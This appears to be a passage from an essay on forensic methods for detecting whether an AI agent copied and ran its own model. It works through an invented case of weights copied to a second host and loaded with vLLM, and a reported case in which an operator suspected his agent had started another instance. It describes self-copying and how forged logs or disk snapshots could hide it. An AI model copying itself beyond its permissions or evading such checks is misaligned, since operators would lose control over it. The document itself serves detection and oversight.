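| 00:12:58 | vLLM (process 4471) starts | 00:13:42 | 00:12:57–00:12:59 | Host B, audit log |
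| 00:13:18 | vLLM's child, process 4502, begins opening the twelve files | 00:14:02 | 00:13:17–00:13:19 | Host B, audit log |
| 00:13:30 | Inference server on host A restarts after an update and opens the original files | 00:13:30 | 00:13:29–00:13:31 | Host A, audit log |
| 00:13:46 | Process 4502 holds 72 GB of GPU memory; the card was empty 30 seconds earlier | 00:14:30 | 00:13:45–00:13:48 | Host B, GPU log |
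| 00:14:28 | vLLM reports that it is generating 27 tokens per second | 00:15:12 | 00:14:27–00:14:30 | Host B, vLLM's saved output |
| 02:00:03 | Backup service takes a snapshot of host B's disk | 02:00:03 | 02:00:02–02:00:05 | Cloud audit trail |

The two transcript rows take their times from host A's audit entries for the same commands.

The clock correction reverses the order of two events, which changes how they look. In recorded time, the server on host A restarted at 00:13:30 and vLLM started on host B twelve seconds later. That looks like a standby server taking over while the main one is down, which would be innocent. In corrected time, vLLM started about half a minute before the restart, and the two intervals don't overlap, so the restart can't have caused vLLM to start.

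The timeline meets the order condition. The copy was complete by 00:07:51, and the load began no earlier than 00:13:17, at least 5 minutes and 26 seconds later.

To check whether the loaded files are the copied ones, the investigators work backwards from the GPU. Process 4502 held the GPU's memory, and the audit log shows that it opened twelve files. Their inode numbers match those of the twelve files that process 4412 wrote. Process 4412 descended from the login that used the agent's key, and that login's source port matches the flow record for the 56 GB from host A.

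The audit log and the loading speed both rule out that host B read the original files from host A through a shared network folder. Files in such a folder would have a different device number in the log. The GPU memory filled in at most 33 seconds, and moving 54 GB in that time requires about 13 gigabits per second, but the connection between the hosts carries only one gigabit per second.

Heinzl and Nissl suggest that such a conclusion should come with the identifiers of the records behind it, the reasoning steps and the assumptions it needs. None of the detection systems they surveyed produces this. In the invented case, this supporting material would fit on a page. The main assumptions are that host B's clock did not step between the copy and the load, that nobody deleted the files and freed their inode numbers, and that the audit log is genuine.

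### Five explanations

Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, teaches investigators to list the plausible explanations, predict what traces each would leave, and look for those traces. The invented case has five plausible explanations: nobody loaded or even read the copy; a backup or scanner read it; somebody restarted the original model; a program loaded the copy on host B; or somebody moved the copy and loaded it elsewhere.

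The table shows what each explanation would leave behind if it alone accounted for what happened. Any two explanations differ in at least one column, and that column's heading gives the row or record that distinguishes them.

| Explanation | Scanner or backup opens the files (00:09:31) | vLLM opens the files on host B (00:13:18) | GPU memory fills on host B (00:13:46) | Server on host A restarts (00:13:30) | Weights leave host B (flow log, cloud audit trail) |
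|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loaded or read the copy | No | No | No | No | No |
| A backup or scanner read it | Yes | No | No | No | Only for a backup |
| Somebody restarted the original | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A program loaded the copy on host B | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody moved it and loaded it elsewhere | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the investigators found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the snapshot |

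The scanner did read the copy, and the original did restart, but these innocent explanations don't account for every row of the timeline. Scanning a file doesn't normally fill the GPU's memory, and a restart on host A can't make a process on host B open files.

The restart could have misled an investigator with worse records. Both servers use the same model name, so a dashboard that lists only "model loaded" and the name would look the same after a restart as after the copy was loaded. The GPU reading distinguishes the two because it comes from the card in host B.

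The possibility that somebody moved the copy is the hardest to exclude, because most of the evidence would be on a machine the investigators don't know about. They have to show that the weights never left. Suppose the provider's flow log has no skipped periods and shows that host B sent 0.4 GB in total between the copying and noon on Wednesday, when the investigators disconnected it. That is too little to include the whole model, since even a four-bit version takes up 13.5 GB.

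The snapshot contains the weights, and somebody could create a new machine from it without sending anything through host B's network connection. An investigator who checked only the network flows would miss this. The cloud audit trail would record the new machine's creation, and would also record any sharing of the snapshot with another account. If the investigators have searched every region and found neither kind of entry, they can be fairly confident that nobody used the snapshot to run the model.

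### Casey's certainty scale

Investigators also need a way to express how good the evidence is. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, proposed a scale with seven levels:

| Level | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because of signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
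| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as clock error or lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

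In 2002, Casey thought no digital evidence reached C6. An ordinary system log entry with nothing to support it gets C2, and a cryptographically signed one gets C4.

In the invented case, the evidence that a complete copy arrived on host B rates C5, because the forwarded audit log and the router's flow record agree and the agent could alter neither. The evidence that the copy was loaded rates C4. It comes from host B's protected audit log and its GPU log, which are both from the same machine. The evidence that the model produced output rates only C2 on its own, because vLLM's output went to a file that the agent's account could edit. A GPU reading that showed the card was busy at the same time would raise that rating.

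Casey's levels originally applied to data rather than conclusions, because people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. The 2025 wording grades the evidence in light of each competing explanation. Under it, the same rows get C4 for the explanation that the copy was loaded on host B, and C0 for the explanation that nobody read the copy, which the audit log contradicts. The other three explanations, each taken as a complete account, probably deserve C1, because the GPU reading and the opened files fit them very poorly.

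Labels such as "probable" can still cause trouble in court. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism*, criticise a similar scale by Graeme Horsman because examiners using it state opinions directly on what happened. They consider this unsuitable for an expert's report at trial and want examiners to measure uncertainty with probability. The usual method is to estimate how probable a record would be under each of two explanations, then divide one probability by the other.

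For the entries that show a program opening the weight files, the likelihood ratio between a load and a scan is about 1, because both would almost certainly produce them. For the GPU reading, an investigator might put the probability at 95% if vLLM loaded the model and 0.1% if only a scanner read it, allowing for an unrelated job that happened to start in the same half-minute. The reading is then 950 times as probable if the model was loaded. Both percentages are guesses, but a colleague can dispute them more easily than a bare C4. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, by AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, combines Casey's scale with Bayesian reasoning, so investigators can use both.

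### Why two logs can count as one

Moving from C4 to C5 requires independent sources, and it is easy to count sources as independent when they are not. Casey describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect claimed to have been at work. His alibi depended largely on when somebody had last configured a network device, a Shiva Fastpath. The device had no clock and took the time from a Macintosh that the suspect controlled. Only the Macintosh kept a log of the configuration. Investigators had not seized it, so nobody could establish whether he had faked the time, and a court convicted him. Casey rates the timestamp C2.

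If the investigators had seized the Macintosh and found the same time there, both records would have taken their time from the same clock. Their agreement would not have been further evidence that the time was right, because a false time on the Macintosh would have appeared in both.

Forwarded logs raise the same problem. Casey shows that on a typical Unix machine, a user without administrator rights could add an entry with any date to the system log. If the machine forwards its log, the log server also receives the false entry, so the two copies match.

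Seven of the twelve rows in the invented timeline come from host B and use its clock, so they count as one source for the time of the load, however well they agree. A second source would have to measure host B from outside. Cloud providers often record how much a rented machine reads from its disk, and a 54 GB read at about 00:13 would raise the evidence for the load to C5. The absence of such a read would mean little, because host B had received the files minutes earlier and may still have had them in memory.

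### Changing one fact at a time

Of 38 papers on recent detection systems that Heinzl and Nissl checked, 28 either assume the records are trustworthy or exclude tampering from their scope. None identifies which of its conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged. Investigators can check whether their own verdict would hold by changing one fact and running the test again.

Host B's log shows that the copy was complete 5 minutes and 28 seconds before vLLM opened the files. If host B's clock could have been up to ten minutes fast, the opening, recorded at 00:14:02, could have happened as early as 00:04:02, nearly four minutes before the router recorded the last packet. But a constant error would shift both of host B's times equally, leaving their order unchanged. Only a backward step of more than 5 minutes and 28 seconds in the clock could have reversed that order, and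 the audit log's serial numbers would reveal such a step, so the evidence stays at C4.

The clock error would matter if the agent had used scp and the audit log did not cover the files' arrival. The only record of when the copy ended would then be the router's. If host B's clock could have been more than 6 minutes and 10 seconds fast, the load might have begun before the copy was complete. The investigators could then say only that vLLM opened these files, perhaps too early to load all of them, and the evidence would drop to C3.

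Without a file-access log, the timeline would lose the inode numbers, and with them most of the evidence that the loaded files were the copy. vLLM's start entry would still list the copied folder's path among its arguments, which is a strong hint, but the agent could have made that path lead to different files. The 72 GB of GPU memory in use would be consistent with almost any model. The files' access times would not help, because they would probably show the scanner's read at 00:09:31 and not the load four minutes later. The verdict would then be that host B loaded a model after the copy arrived, possibly the copy itself, at C3.

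If the GPU data are missing instead, the investigators can still identify the files as the copy, but they can't tell whether the load succeeded. vLLM opened those files but may then have run out of memory. The only sign of success would be vLLM's output, which the agent could have edited. The evidence for an attempted load stays at C4, while the evidence for a completed load falls to C2.

A start entry for vLLM with no exit entry doesn't prove that it kept running, because the exit may not have been recorded. Casey describes a harassment case in which login records seemed to show that a suspect had been logged in for more than five days, but the computer had failed to record his logout. The process records showed that nothing had been running under his account at the time, and they implicated somebody else.

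The evidence for the load would drop the most, to C2, if the agent had administrator rights on host B and host B did not forward its logs. The timeline would keep all its rows, but every row about the load would come from a machine that the agent could alter. Heinzl and Nissl point out that forged times can be perfectly consistent with one another, so the neat sequence would be little reassurance. The router would still show that 56 GB had arrived.

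### The DarkWake case

At least one operator has seriously suspected an agent of copying itself and used a timeline to find out whether it had. Everything known about the case comes from the operator's own website. The main account, *The Forensics* (FootGun, 2026), was written by one of the operator's AI agents, which also carried out the investigation.

On the evening of 14 February 2026, the operator, Peter, closed the lid of a MacBook that ran two other agents, AeonByte and Síofra. About 15 minutes later, at 19:17:47 Pacific time, he messaged AeonByte on Discord. AeonByte answered seven seconds later from a machine that was supposed to be asleep. Peter tried Síofra at 19:19:07 and got no answer. He wondered whether AeonByte had started another instance of itself elsewhere.

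AeonByte used a model on Anthropic's servers, so a copy of it would have contained no weights, like copies of the hosted agents in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). Peter therefore had no model load to look for, and had to determine whether a second harness had started on another machine.

FootGun answered that the MacBook had not stayed asleep. In a macOS state called DarkWake, the processor and network come on briefly while the screen stays dark. According to the power log, the MacBook entered DarkWake at 19:17:18 and went back to sleep at 19:18:03, and both Peter's message and AeonByte's reply fell within those 45 seconds. It went to sleep again at 19:18:56 and stayed asleep for 119 seconds. The message to Síofra arrived 11 seconds into that sleep.

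The explanation holds only if the MacBook's clock agreed fairly well with Discord's. If the MacBook's clock was more than 9 seconds fast, the reply came after the laptop had gone back to sleep, and if it was more than 11 seconds slow, the laptop was still awake when Peter wrote to Síofra. A laptop that sets its clock over the internet is normally off by much less than that. The program that connected AeonByte to Discord also logged activity at 19:17:50 by the MacBook's clock, and that time can be compared with the power log without correction.

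The published chat, *Raw Transcript* (2026), shows how FootGun reached this explanation. It dropped its first explanation when Peter pointed out that Síofra had stayed silent, and its second when the system logs contradicted it. It then said it had the full picture, although Peter had not yet given it the power log. When Peter mentioned the log, FootGun said that a different explanation would be needed if the log had no DarkWake entries. The log did contain them, so the explanation was consistent with evidence that could have ruled it out.

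Síofra's silence is weaker evidence against a move than it seems. FootGun asks why Síofra would stay silent if AeonByte had moved to another host. But if only AeonByte had moved, Síofra would have been left on a sleeping laptop, unable to reply to Peter. The stronger evidence is that the MacBook logged activity at the time of the reply, from what FootGun says was the same process as before.

FootGun also reports that AeonByte's Discord credential was used from the MacBook's usual network address. The published chat doesn't record this, and the report lists an alert for unexpected addresses as something the operator still needed. The full logs are not public either. As published, the evidence that the reply came from the MacBook deserves C2, because one operator's site is the only source. It would deserve C4 if the logs are as FootGun describes them, because Discord's times and the MacBook's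 logs would then agree.

The published evidence doesn't rule out a copy. The original AeonByte probably sent the reply, but a second instance could have existed without answering anything. The files that make up such an agent are small enough to go unnoticed on a network, and Peter already ran other agents on a separate server, whose logs haven't been published. Nothing suggests that a copy existed, though, and if the DarkWake explanation is right, no event requires a copy to explain it.

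A better test is to look for requests made while the MacBook was asleep. It could not have sent any to Anthropic's service during the 119 seconds it slept, or during any longer sleep that night. If AeonByte had its own key for the service, a request made with that key in one of those periods would have come from something other than the MacBook. Anthropic's usage records could show whether any such request was made, if their timestamps were precise enough.
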